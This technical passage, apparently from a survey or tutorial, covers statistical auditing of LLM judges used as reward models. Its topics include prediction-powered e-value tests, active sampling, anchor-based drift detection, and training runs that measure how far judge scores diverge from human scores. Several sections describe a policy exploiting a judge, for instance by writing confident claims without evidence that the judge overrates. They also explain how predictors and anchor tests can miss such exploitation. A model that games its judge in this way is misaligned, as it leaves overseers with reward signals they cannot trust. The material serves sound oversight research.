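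Targeted audits can find rare exploits sooner. Suppose an automatic detector flags 2% of responses, and these include 80% of the exploits. If the developer audits four of the eight flagged responses and six of the other 392 in each iteration, she will find about sixteen times as many exploits as with ten uniform audits. Her evidence about exploits that the detector misses will be slightly weaker, because after 400 iterations she will have audited 2,400 unflagged responses instead of about 3,900. If all 2,400 are clean, the failure rate among unflagged responses could still be as high as 0.125%.

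## Using predictions to reduce the number of human labels

The developer already knows the judge reward J of every response. The average of J over the 400 responses in one iteration is accurate to about 0.01. Nearly all the uncertainty about the gap therefore comes from the mean of the physicians' score H, since physicians have scored only ten of those responses. A model that predicted their scores on the other 390 could replace many audits if the developer could correct the model's errors.

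Prediction-powered methods supply the correction. Let f be the predicted human score of a response. As before, q is its audit probability and A is 1 if it is audited and 0 if not. The estimate of mean human-audited reward is

average of f + average of A(H - f)/q,

where both averages run over all the responses. By the same weighting argument as for Z, the second term has the mean of H - f, so the estimate is right on average however poor the predictions are.

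The obvious predictor is the judge itself. With f = J, the correction term is -A(J - H)/q, or -Z, where Z is the weighted gap. Subtracting the resulting estimate of human-audited reward from the average of J leaves the average of Z, which the developer already had. Using the judge as the predictor can therefore narrow the interval for human-audited reward, but not the interval for the gap.

To save labels on the gap, she needs a different f. For any predictor,

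D = (J - f) + (f - H).

She can compute the first part for every response without using physicians' time. The second part is the predictor's own gap, which she can measure only through audits. A predictor reduces the number of audits needed if its errors vary less than the judge's.

### Choosing a predictor

She can start by recalibrating the judge. Suppose H has a standard deviation of 0.35, J of 0.25 and D of 0.3, which implies a correlation of 0.54 between the two scores. With ten audits, the standard error for the gap is 0.11 if she ignores the judge's scores when predicting H, and 0.095 if she uses f = J. The best straight-line prediction of H from J lowers it only slightly further, to 0.093.

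Recalibration helps more when the judge's error depends strongly on its score. In the top-tenth example, the judge errs only on the highest-scored answers, so subtracting 0.5 from those scores predicts H perfectly. Recalibration helps least late in training if the policy earns nearly the same high score on every answer, because J then no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

A second judge can use information that the first one missed. Its value depends on how much of the variation in D it leaves unexplained. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give a variance formula which, for the gap of N responses, becomes

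[Var(D) + E[(H - f)² × (1/q - 1)]]/N.

The table applies it to one iteration of the running case, with 400 responses, each with a 2.5% chance of being audited, and prediction errors that average zero.

| Variance of prediction errors, relative to Var(D) | Standard error of the gap | Number of plain audits with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200% | 0.133 | 5 |
| 100% | 0.095 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.085 | 12 |
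| 50% | 0.068 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 45 |

The second judge has to predict physicians' labels well where the first judge is wrong, and high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that different language models often make highly correlated errors. Their method takes scores from several judges and learns from past audits how to combine them, without assuming that any judge is unbiased.

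### Betting with predictions

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, turn this kind of estimate into a sequential test. If the developer audited every response, each would multiply her wealth by the factor

e(D) = 1 + λ(D - ε).

For an unaudited response she can only compute the predicted factor e(g), where g = J - f is the predicted gap. Multiplying predicted factors together would not give a valid test, because a predictor that exaggerates the gap would make her rich even if the null hypothesis were true. Csillag and colleagues therefore add a weighted correction:

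new factor = e(g) + A × [e(D) - e(g)]/q.

For any given response, A has mean q, so the correction has mean e(D) - e(g) and the predicted factor cancels:

e(g) + q × [e(D) - e(g)]/q = e(D).

The new factor thus has the same mean as the factor under full auditing, and that mean is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

The factor must also never be negative. Suppose e always lies between a and b, with a above zero. An unaudited response gives e(g), which is at least a. An audited response gives

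[e(D) - (1 - q) × e(g)]/q,

which is smallest when e(D) = a and e(g) = b. It stays nonnegative if a ≥ (1 - q)b, or

q ≥ 1 - a/b.

With a tolerance of 0.05 and a bet of 0.5, a is 0.475 and b is 1.475, so the developer would have to audit at least 68% of responses. With a bet of 0.05, the minimum falls to 9.6%.

This bound is stricter than necessary for the gap. It allows for D = -1 together with g = 1, which is impossible for a single response because D = -1 requires J = 0 and g = 1 requires J = 1. If f lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is a response that the judge and the predictor both score 0 and the physician scores 1. The largest bet is then 1/(1/q + ε), or about 0.10 for q = 0.1, the same as without a predictor. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, likewise find that adding a predictor leaves the limit unchanged when they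 bet that a loss between 0 and 1 is low. A cautious predictor, with f never below 0.5, raises the limit to about 0.18 for q = 0.1.

Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.90 and the second judge predicts that a physician would give it 0.60, so g is 0.30. The tolerance and the bet are both 0.05, and q is 0.1.

| Outcome | Factor with the prediction | Factor without it |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1.0125 | 0.9975 |
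| Audit, physician gives 0.50 | 1.0625 | 1.1975 |
| Audit, physician gives 0.80 | 0.9125 | 1.0475 |

In the last row, wealth falls even though the physician found a gap of 0.10, above the tolerance, because the prediction of 0.30 was too high. The ten-fold weight also cancels the gains from similar predictions on unaudited answers. If the physician would give 0.50, the mean factor is 1.0175 in both columns (0.9 × 1.0125 + 0.1 × 1.0625 with the prediction). The prediction reduces the factor's spread without changing its mean. This raises the factor's average logarithm, which determines how fast wealth grows.

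The developer still has to fix λ before the policy produces the response, but f and q may depend on the response and the judge's score. She can retrain the predictor after every audit, as long as f for a given response never uses that response's human score. Fitting a predictor to all the audits at the end and using it to recompute past wealth would invalidate the test.

Csillag and colleagues prove that the new wealth is an e-process whenever the original is one, so it can replace the original in other procedures. They made this replacement in a change-detection method by Shekhar and Ramdas. The prediction-powered version located the change accurately, while the version using only labelled cases detected no change.

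### A monitoring study with 0.5% of the labels

Csillag and colleagues come closest to auditing a judge in a study that monitors a classifier of forest cover types. The null hypothesis is that the classifier's error rate never exceeds the rate measured before deployment by more than a tolerance, for example 0.05. The test rejects this hypothesis when its wealth reaches 20. Only about one case in 200 gets a true label, which limits the bets to roughly 0.005. A second model, retrained whenever a new label arrives, predicts whether the classifier is wrong on each case.

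The experiment compared four methods on an unaltered stream of data and on one where a growing share of the labels was switched, reaching 100% halfway through. No method rejected on the unaltered stream. On the corrupted one, the prediction-powered test rejected much sooner than a test that used only the labelled cases, although both had the same labels. A version that chose which cases to label rejected slightly earlier still, using slightly more labels. The fourth method treated the second model's predictions as true labels. It rejected first, but before the error rate had passed the tolerance, so this was a false alarm with very high apparent confidence.

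That last result is a reason for developers not to replace physicians with a stronger judge. The speed of the prediction-powered test is harder to transfer to judges, since the corruption eventually made every label wrong. A judge's gap would normally grow less and in ways that are harder to predict.

The method needs each response to have a known probability of being randomly drawn for audit. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by predicting a range for each missing label and betting as if the least favourable value in the range were true. The test also has to allow for ranges that miss the physician's score. If 10% of them miss, the test subtracts at least 0.10 from the gap, so with a tolerance of 0.05 it could never detect a gap below 0.15. The miss rate may also rise as the policy changes.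 A developer who controls the audit draw can set the probabilities, so has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

### How many audits a predictor saves

In the 71-audit example, the judge wrongly passes 25% of answers and wrongly fails 5%, and the tolerance is 0.05. In the table, the audit probability is 0.1 and the bet is the best permitted constant for each predictor.

| Second judge | Approximate audits to a halt |
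|---|---|
| None | 71 |
| Finds half of the first judge's errors | 44 |
| Finds 80% of them | 30 |
| Finds all of them | 22 |
| Finds none, and wrongly predicts a fail for 20% of the answers rated correctly | 113 |

Csillag and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. The loss in average log-wealth per response, compared with auditing every response with the same bets, is at most a constant times the average prediction error. The theorem requires audit probabilities strictly above the minimum.

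Even with a perfect predictor, the developer in this example needs 22 audits, because she doesn't know that it is perfect and has to keep her bets small in case it isn't. When every response has the same audit probability and f can take any value from 0 to 1, the expected number of audits is at least log(1/α) divided by the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance. In this example, that minimum is 3.00/0.15, or 20 audits. It would be 60 if the gap were only 0.05 above the tolerance.

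### Sending audits where predictions are weakest

The developer can also use predictions to decide which responses to audit. The prediction error replaces the gap in Neyman's rule, so q is proportional to the square root of the mean squared prediction error among similar responses. Xu and colleagues derive this rule by maximizing a lower bound on the growth of wealth. If f is the best possible prediction, q is proportional to the standard deviation of the human score given everything known about the response.

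This can change which answers are audited. In the top-tenth example, the rule without a predictor concentrates audits on the highest-scored answers. Once the predictor has learned the pattern, the rule shifts audits to answers whose physician scores are hard to predict.

Gao and colleagues split the variance of an estimate of mean human score into a predictable part, which the audit plan doesn't affect, and an unpredictable part, which is the average of σ²/q over the responses. Here q is the probability of auditing a response, and σ is the standard deviation of its human score given what is known before the audit. They audit all responses with equal probability until they have at least 30 labels. They then estimate σ from past audits and set q in proportion to it, never below a fixed floor. The complete method saved about a fifth of the labels on one dataset.

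The possible gain depends on how much σ varies. If half the responses have a σ of 0.25 and half 0.35, the ideal allocation reduces the unpredictable part by only 3%. With values of 0.1 and 0.4, the reduction is 26%. But if the developer mixes up the two groups in the second case, the unpredictable part becomes 2.4 times as large as under uniform auditing.

### Does adaptive allocation help?

Zrnic and Candès proposed the approach in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) and reported how much of the labelling budget it saved at equal accuracy. Li and colleagues, including Zrnic and Candès, later showed how it can fail. They estimated a politician's approval rate from survey data with a model trained on few cases, so it estimated its own uncertainty poorly. Over 500 trials, active sampling was less accurate than uniform sampling, and its accuracy varied much more.

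Their remedy is to mix the two plans,

q = (1 - ρ) × active probability + ρ × uniform probability,

and to choose the ρ between 0 and 1 that minimizes the estimated variance. A further safeguard allows for errors in that estimate. In large samples the mixture does at least as well as either plan, if the developer can estimate the best ρ accurately.

In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) question whether the active part contributes anything. They reran the original sequential method, which gives equal weight to the two plans, and compared it with purely uniform sampling on three real datasets and a synthetic one. Uniform sampling gave intervals of similar width, often slightly narrower. They also tested a rule that quickly settles on a constant probability, with budgets of 15% to 40% of the labels and 50 trials per setting. It matched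 the original method, and both beat a baseline that sampled uniformly but never updated its predictor. This suggests much of the sequential method's advantage came from retraining the predictor.

Their theory supports a narrower claim than their experiments. It covers audit probabilities p that can depend on past data but not on the current response. The prediction error then adds E[(H - f)²]/p to the variance. This term falls as p rises, so the best p is the highest the budget permits. They prove that an online learning rule converges to this p. The proof doesn't establish whether a rule that uses the current response, as Xu, Gao and their colleagues recommend, could do better. The analysis also caps p separately in every round, so it doesn't address whether a developer should hold back audits while her predictor is accurate and use them when it starts to fail.

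More recent evidence favours active sampling when the predictor is decent. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) used the original datasets, predictors and sampling probabilities, but fixed the total number of labels. It compared active and uniform sampling with the same predictor to isolate the effect of choosing which items to label. Active sampling narrowed the intervals for two politicians' approval ratings by 11% and 12%, equivalent to needing a little over a fifth fewer labels. The largest reduction, 41%, was for a regression coefficient. A predictor trained on incomes in California also worked for four other states, reducing the typical error by 15% even though it overestimated their mean incomes by 8% to 29%.

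A very bad predictor made active sampling less accurate than uniform sampling. When Skalnes and Oberst distorted a predictor until its estimate of a politician's approval was 65% instead of 30%, active sampling had a typical error 86% larger than uniform sampling. Active sampling would need about 3.5 times as many labels to make up the difference. They recommend uniform sampling, or a different model for choosing the sample, when the predictor is heavily biased.

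The two sets of experiments may disagree because their uncertainty estimates differed in quality. Sfyraki and Wang trained their models during the experiment on the labels they collected, whereas Skalnes and Oberst started with models that were already trained. An audited training run is closer to Sfyraki and Wang's setup, with ten new labels per iteration and a policy that keeps changing.

Both groups also measured ordinary large-sample intervals at the end of data collection. Unequal probabilities weaken a betting test more than they weaken those intervals, as the top-tenth example showed, so a developer who runs a betting test would probably do best to work on the predictor and keep q uniform or nearly uniform.

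### When the policy deceives the predictor too

The probability of a false halt stays at or below α even with a bad predictor, because f cancels from the mean of the factor whatever value f takes. A bad predictor can only delay a justified halt, as in the last row of the table of second judges, where the number of audits rises from 71 to 113.

The predictor is most likely to fail when the policy is exploiting the judge. Suppose physicians dislike confident answers without evidence, but both judges reward them. As the policy learns to write such answers, J and f rise together, the predicted gap J - f stays near zero, and the whole increase in J - H appears in f - H, which only physicians can measure. In the 71-audit example, a second judge that used to find 80% of the errors would have reduced the number of audits before the halt to 30. If the policy moves to errors that the second judge never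 finds, the halt takes about 71 audits again. The saving is largest for errors that a stronger judge could have caught without physicians.

Active allocation can make this worse because it assigns few audits to answers on which the predictor seems reliable. Li and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident and that uncertainty estimates also go wrong when the data shift. Suppose 10% of responses contain an exploit, and all of these look safe. With a uniform audit probability of 0.1, a physician sees on average one such answer per 100 responses. If the allocation rule has reduced q to 0.02 for safe-looking answers, the physician sees one per 500.

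The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the second judge's scores out of the training reward, so that the policy is not directly rewarded for exploiting them. She can also use the same audits to track f - H separately. If it rises, her predictor is getting worse, and she should retrain it on recent audits or stop relying on it.

An auditor can guard against a failing predictor by splitting the starting money equally between a test that uses the predictor and one that doesn't, and stopping when their total reaches 20. If the predictor becomes useless, this takes about 87 audits instead of 71, as with a two-sided confidence sequence. If the second judge still finds 80% of the errors, it takes about 37 audits instead of 30.

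## Replays on data with human or reference labels

Most of the label counts given so far come from formulas and invented examples. Researchers can test such counts with a replay. They take a fully labeled dataset, hide the labels, feed the items to the statistical method one at a time, and reveal a label whenever the method selects an item for labeling. Since they know the true average, they can count how often an interval excluded it and how often an alarm was false.

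In the three replay studies below, no policy trains on the judge's scores, so the responses never shift toward the judge's errors. The bound on false halts holds whether or not a policy trains on those scores, but delays and label savings measured on fixed data may not carry over to a training run.

### Agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena

Gao and colleagues tested their method, AAELI (Adaptive Human Auditing and Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference), on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to a prompt. They used it to estimate how often a language model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picks the same answer as the human voter. The true rate in these data is about 62%. Three cheaper models also judged every comparison, but only to help predict where the main judge and the human would agree. Each run drew comparisons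 at random with replacement, so the true rate never changed.

AAELI's audit probability q, which is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the label, had a floor of 0.05 and an average of 0.2. From earlier labels, AAELI also forecasts the chance f that judge and human agree on a comparison. For each candidate value m of the agreement rate, it then bets on

f* - m + A × (Y - f*)/q,

where Y is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 for an audited comparison and 0 for the rest. The number f* is a recalibrated forecast of the form c + d × f, and AAELI learns c and d from past items. As in other prediction-powered bets, the forecast cancels from the mean, which is the true rate minus m.

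The main theoretical result concerns the recalibration. A bettor who doesn't know the best c and d could spread her money over every combination of the vote and the two correction terms. After n items this lowers log-wealth by roughly 1.5 × log n, while betting on one learned combination lowers it by only 0.5 × log n. At 10,000 items the reductions are about 13.8 and 4.6, a large difference compared with the log-wealth of 3.00 needed to reject a candidate. Learning the combination along the way doesn't reduce log-wealth any further in large samples.

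Gao and colleagues also estimated the average political leaning of news articles in the AllSides dataset and the share of misinformation among headlines in the Misinfo dataset. The table gives the average number of human labels needed for an interval of width 0.10. The best competing method in each case was Li, Zrnic and Candès's mixture of active and uniform sampling, which Gao and colleagues converted into a confidence sequence.

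| Dataset | True value | Labels with AAELI | Labels with the best rival | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | about 870 | about 1,100 | 21% |
| AllSides | 0.52 | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Misinfo | 0.55 | 616 | 742 | 17% |

The reduction in labels tended to be larger for narrower intervals. On AllSides, reaching a width of 0.06 took 1,032 labels with AAELI and 1,342 with the best competing method.

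All the rivals in these comparisons used predictions, so the results leave out the simplest alternative, auditing at random and betting on the votes alone. By a rough calculation, this would take about 1,150 labels on Chatbot Arena if the bettor spread her money evenly over constant bets, and about 700 if she tuned her bet beforehand for a width of 0.10. The best rival therefore did about as well as using no predictions, and AAELI did better than an untuned bettor but worse than a tuned one. It is probably hard to predict from three cheap judges whether a fourth will agree with one person's vote. On Misinfo the predictions clearly helped, since even a tuned bettor without them would need about 730 labels.

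To check coverage, Gao and colleagues recorded the share of runs in which every interval so far had contained the true value. This share stayed above 95% to the end of the stream for every method on all three datasets. It also stayed above 95% in 500 simulated runs of 10,000 items each. They then made the simulated judges worse in three ways: inflating all their scores, raising the correlation between their errors from 0.16 to 0.82, and making them all fail on the same 8% of items. Coverage held each time, as the theory requires, and AAELI still needed the fewest labels.

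In the simulations, sampling items for audit in proportion to the estimated standard deviation of the human label needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach a width of 0.06. Auditing the items on which the judges were undecided did no better than uniform sampling, and auditing those on which they disagreed with one another did much worse. This is a reason for developers with several judges not to audit the judges' disagreements first.

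An agreement rate bounds the gap but does not determine it. If the judge and the human each pass or fail every answer and agree on 62% of them, the gap could be anywhere from -0.38 to 0.38, depending on how many of the disagreements are false passes. A developer can estimate the gap with the same method by setting Y to (D + 1)/2, which also lies between 0 and 1. An interval of width 0.10 for the mean of Y corresponds to one of width 0.20 for the gap.

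The more serious restriction is that AAELI's confidence sequence assumes a constant population with a fixed mean. At ten audits per iteration, collecting 870 labels would take 87 iterations, and the policy would change throughout. The method therefore suits a frozen policy, such as one the developer is re-examining after a halt. It also treats each human label as correct, although two people shown the same pair of answers often vote differently.

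### Harder questions for a deployed model

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) allows the population to change. It adds predictions to Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, which raises an alarm when the running average of a loss exceeds its baseline by more than a tolerance. The deployed model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense and medicine. The loss was 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

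At each step, the monitor received 16 questions, with the correct answer to only one of them. A second language model answered all 16, and the monitor computed a predicted loss by treating the second model's answers as correct. Its estimate for the step was

η × (average predicted loss on the 15 unlabelled questions) + (true loss - η × predicted loss on the labelled question).

Suppose η is 1 and the second model disagrees with the deployed model on 6 of the 15 unlabelled questions, so the first term is 0.4. If the deployed model got the labelled question wrong and the second model disagreed with its answer, the other two terms cancel and the estimate is 0.4. If the second model made the same mistake, the estimate is 1.4. A single estimate can be far from the true loss, but the estimates equal it on average.

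The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. The monitor computes it from the previous 60 steps. It is high when predicted and true losses rise and fall together, and near zero when they are unrelated, in which case the estimate uses the label alone.

From step 200, Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions, chosen because another model had failed them. The running average of the true loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and about step 530 without them, so predictions shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220. At one label per step, the predictions saved about 30 labels and required about 8,000 answers from the second model.

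A better second model saved more, as the average alarm times show.

| Second model | Alarm with η fixed at 1 | Alarm with η learned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | step 519 | step 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | step 492 | step 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | step 486 | step 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 |

With GPT-4.1 the delay was 170 steps, about a third shorter than without predictions. Learning η helped most with the weaker models. In a separate test on images with a poor predictor, fixing η at 1 could make the alarm later than with labels alone, whereas learning η performed about as well as labels alone.

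These alarm times depend on a loose error level. The default was 25%, with 20% for the running average and 5% for the baseline, so the guarantee permits a false alarm in one run out of four. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay when the loss is too high from the first step:

delay ≈ log(1/δ) / (λΔ - ψ(λ)v).

Here δ is the error level for the running average, Δ is the excess over the limit, v is the variance of each step's estimate, λ is the size of the bet and ψ(λ) = -log(1 - λ) - λ. Reducing the total error level from 25% to 5%, split in the same proportions, would lower δ from 0.20 to 0.04. This would double log(1/δ) from 1.61 to 3.22, and so double the delay for a given bet. A developer who accepts only a 5% chance of a false halt should expect alarms well after step 500 in a similar experiment.

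To measure the false-alarm rate, they ran repeated trials in which the null hypothesis was true and counted, at each step, the runs that had already crossed the alarm threshold. With a target of 15%, the rate stayed below the target at every step, which supports the guarantee for the set-up they simulated.

The labels came from the benchmarks' answer keys, so nobody had to judge a response during the experiment. An answer key is cheaper and more consistent than a physician's score, and the experiment monitored the model's accuracy rather than the gap between a judge and a human. The same statistics would apply to a gap rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. But the researchers chose the harder questions in advance, and the second model was accurate enough to provide useful information about them. A policy that learns to score well with a judge may produce answers that also mislead the second model.

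In the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the pictures shown to a classifier, and its true running loss passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used labels alone did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no new labels never raised an alarm. It depends on an assumption about how well the model's confidence tracks its errors, and this kind of noise can weaken that link.

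### A judge that changes without notice

So far the judge has stayed the same. But developers often use a judge through a paid API, and the provider may change it without telling them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, lower-precision weights and new system prompts among the changes made to deployed models. Even an upgrade can cause problems, because *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that newer judge models are not uniformly more reliable.

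If the scores of a deployed product suddenly fall, either the product or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of old responses that humans have already scored. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. The responses and their human scores stay fixed, so the average gap between judge and human scores on the anchors can change only if the judge changes.

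For each scoring criterion, the test rescales the anchor's gap to

g = (J - H + 1)/2

and bets against the claim that the mean of g is still at its starting value, with one bettor expecting a rise and another a fall. The original judge scored every anchor before monitoring began, so the test knows this starting value exactly and needs no margin for error in the baseline. With five criteria there are ten bettors. At an error level of 10%, the test raises an alarm when any of them reaches a wealth of 100.

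Li used two datasets with human ratings, each with 1,498 items. HelpSteer2 contains assistant responses rated on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries rated on four. The judges scored all the items once in advance, and Li then drew simulated streams of 1,200 items from the stored scores. The judge changed at item 300. Each setting had 60 runs.

In the main test of a real version change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient, with average scores rising by 0.03 to 0.07 on the four TL;DR criteria and by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five HelpSteer2 criteria, and almost no change on the fifth. The share of runs in which the anchors detected the change in scores depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge rescored them.

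| Anchors | Rescoring interval | Anchor scores after the change | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20 items | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | every 8 items | about 113 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | every 5 items | 180 | 100% | 83% |

Even with the largest budget, the median delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or roughly 100 and 110 anchor scores. A shift of 0.05 is hard to detect when individual scores from the two judges often differ by much more. For example, the two judges gave identical helpfulness scores to only about two-thirds of HelpSteer2 responses.

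The anchor test runs alongside a second test that monitors the judge's scores on new items for a drop. When both tests raise an alarm, Li's rule attributes the drop to the judge if the anchor test's alarm came first or within a set number of items after the other. The rule fails if there are too few anchors. In one experiment, the judge's scores were 0.25 too low from item 300 onwards. With 50 anchors and a rescore every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and a rescore every 5 items, it did so in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and 6 of the TL;DR runs.

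### Three ways to test the same anchors

Li also compared the betting test, or e-process, with two older methods on identical streams of anchor scores. The first is a z-test at the 5% level on the most recent scores, repeated after every new score, which Li describes as the default in industry. The second is the Page-Hinkley test from the 1950s, which adds up deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. Li set its threshold using 60 separate streams without a change, aiming for a 10% false-alarm rate. The betting test had the same 10% level but needed no such streams.

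In each table cell, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second is for TL;DR. The stricter prompt is another real change, in which the same judge model was told to grade more harshly.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the new version | Detected the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
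| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The z-test's detection rates are misleading. It raised an alarm in every run, but the alarm came before the judge changed in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR. A test that always raises an alarm at some point gives a developer no useful information. Pocock's figures suggest a false-alarm rate between 37% and 53% for about 240 looks, and the z-test's rates are even higher. This is probably because a rolling window discards old scores, so tests far apart in time share no data and have more separate chances to raise a false alarm.

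The e-process raised 2 false alarms in 60 runs on each dataset. That count is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 11.5%, so the theorem is the main evidence that the rate stays below 10%. The new version's 97% detection rate on HelpSteer2 is slightly below the 100% in the table of anchor budgets, probably because two runs raised their alarm before the change and only one of the tables counts those as detections.

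The comparison with Page-Hinkley is more informative, because both methods kept false alarms below 10%. The e-process was far better at finding the small shift from the new version, and it was usually faster. After an artificial drop of 0.25 on HelpSteer2, for example, its median delay was 120 items, compared with 295 for Page-Hinkley. The one exception was the new version on TL;DR, where the e-process took 555 items and Page-Hinkley took 550. Page-Hinkley usually has a second setting, the size of deviation to ignore, but Li reports only one configuration. One tuned to shifts of about 0.05 might have found more of them. It would still need calibration streams in which nothing changes, which a developer doesn't have at the start of a training run.

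### Exploitation of an unchanged judge

New responses never enter the anchor set, so a change in the product cannot affect the anchors. This makes them useful, but it is also their main limitation for reinforcement learning, because a change in the policy cannot affect them either.

Suppose the developer in the running case collects 200 medical answers before training, has physicians score them, and has the judge rescore some of them after every iteration. The judge stays the same, but the policy learns to write confident claims that the judge overrates. Judge reward rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while human-audited reward falls from 0.45 to 0.40, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.40. The judge still gives the old answers their old scores, so the anchor test has no change to detect. Li's other test detects only falling judge scores, and these are rising. If they rise or hold steady on every topic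 and criterion, both null hypotheses are true. By Li's result, the chance that either test raises an alarm is then at most 20%, so the system would report no change in at least 80% of such runs.

Only human scores of the policy's new answers can show this kind of exploitation. Anchors are still useful in a training run if the judge is rented, because a new judge version also changes the gap on fresh answers. If the fresh audits raise an alarm and a well-powered anchor test does not, the policy is the more likely cause. If both raise an alarm, the developer must find out when the judge changed before she can interpret the audits. Two hundred anchors require as many physician scores as 20 iterations of ordinary audits, and rescoring them takes only judge calls. A developer who runs the judge on her own hardware, with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, doesn't need anchors.

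Anchors can also miss some changes in the judge. Li pools all topics, so a new version that is more lenient only about drug doses would be hard to detect. A new version might score the old answers exactly as before but overrate a style that the policy has adopted since. If physicians' standards change during the run, the frozen scores no longer represent them.

Old human labels have the same weakness when a developer uses them to correct the judge's scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate from a labelled sample how often a judge passes correct answers and how often it passes incorrect ones. They then compute

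true accuracy = (judge's pass rate - pass rate for incorrect answers) / (pass rate for correct answers - pass rate for incorrect answers).

Their intervals are for a single planned analysis, so they aren't valid under repeated checks. In one of their examples, the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If half of a policy's answers are correct, the judge passes 60% overall, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 50%. The correction still works if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the two pass rates stay the same. Exploitation raises the pass rate for incorrect answers. If the policy learns to write incorrect answers that the judge passes 70% of the time, the overall pass rate rises to 80%. With the old calibration data, the formula then gives an accuracy of 83%, although half of the answers are still wrong.

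## Training runs that measured the gap

In the experiments below, unlike in the replays, researchers trained a policy on an imperfect judge's scores while a better grader also scored its responses. The better grader was a stronger model, a panel of models, an answer key or a program. No experiment had people grade responses throughout training, so the measured gaps approximate J - H only as far as the better grader agrees with human auditors.

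### A weak and a strong judge

Besides their medical runs, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. The judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. In each domain, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. At each check, the judge and the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to the same 300 test prompts.

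Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the panel's majority vote on the model's answers. If the weights are ignored, the starting gap is roughly the share of criteria the judge wrongly credited minus the share it wrongly denied.

| Judge and domain | Wrongly credited | Wrongly denied | Approximate starting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.035 |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.154 |
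| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.016 |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.031 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, a developer who trusted the panel would have rejected the weak science judge before training began.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked what the policy learned by looking at criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

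The medical policy still improved when trained with the weak judge. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the judge's own reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint. HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, showed a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The weak-judge policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the gain, although its listed scores give 19%. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and had kept nearly all of that by step 450.

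Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the late decline could be chance. The panel members also agree with medical experts only slightly more than the weak judge does, scoring about 80 against its 76 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts' labels (macro-F1). Those labels were for answers by older GPT-4 models, though, and the weak judge may do worse on answers from a policy trained to maximize its scores.

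The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways. In 36% of these cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Auditors could therefore learn what to look for from the first few checkpoints.

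### Why the exploitation rate is not Δ_t

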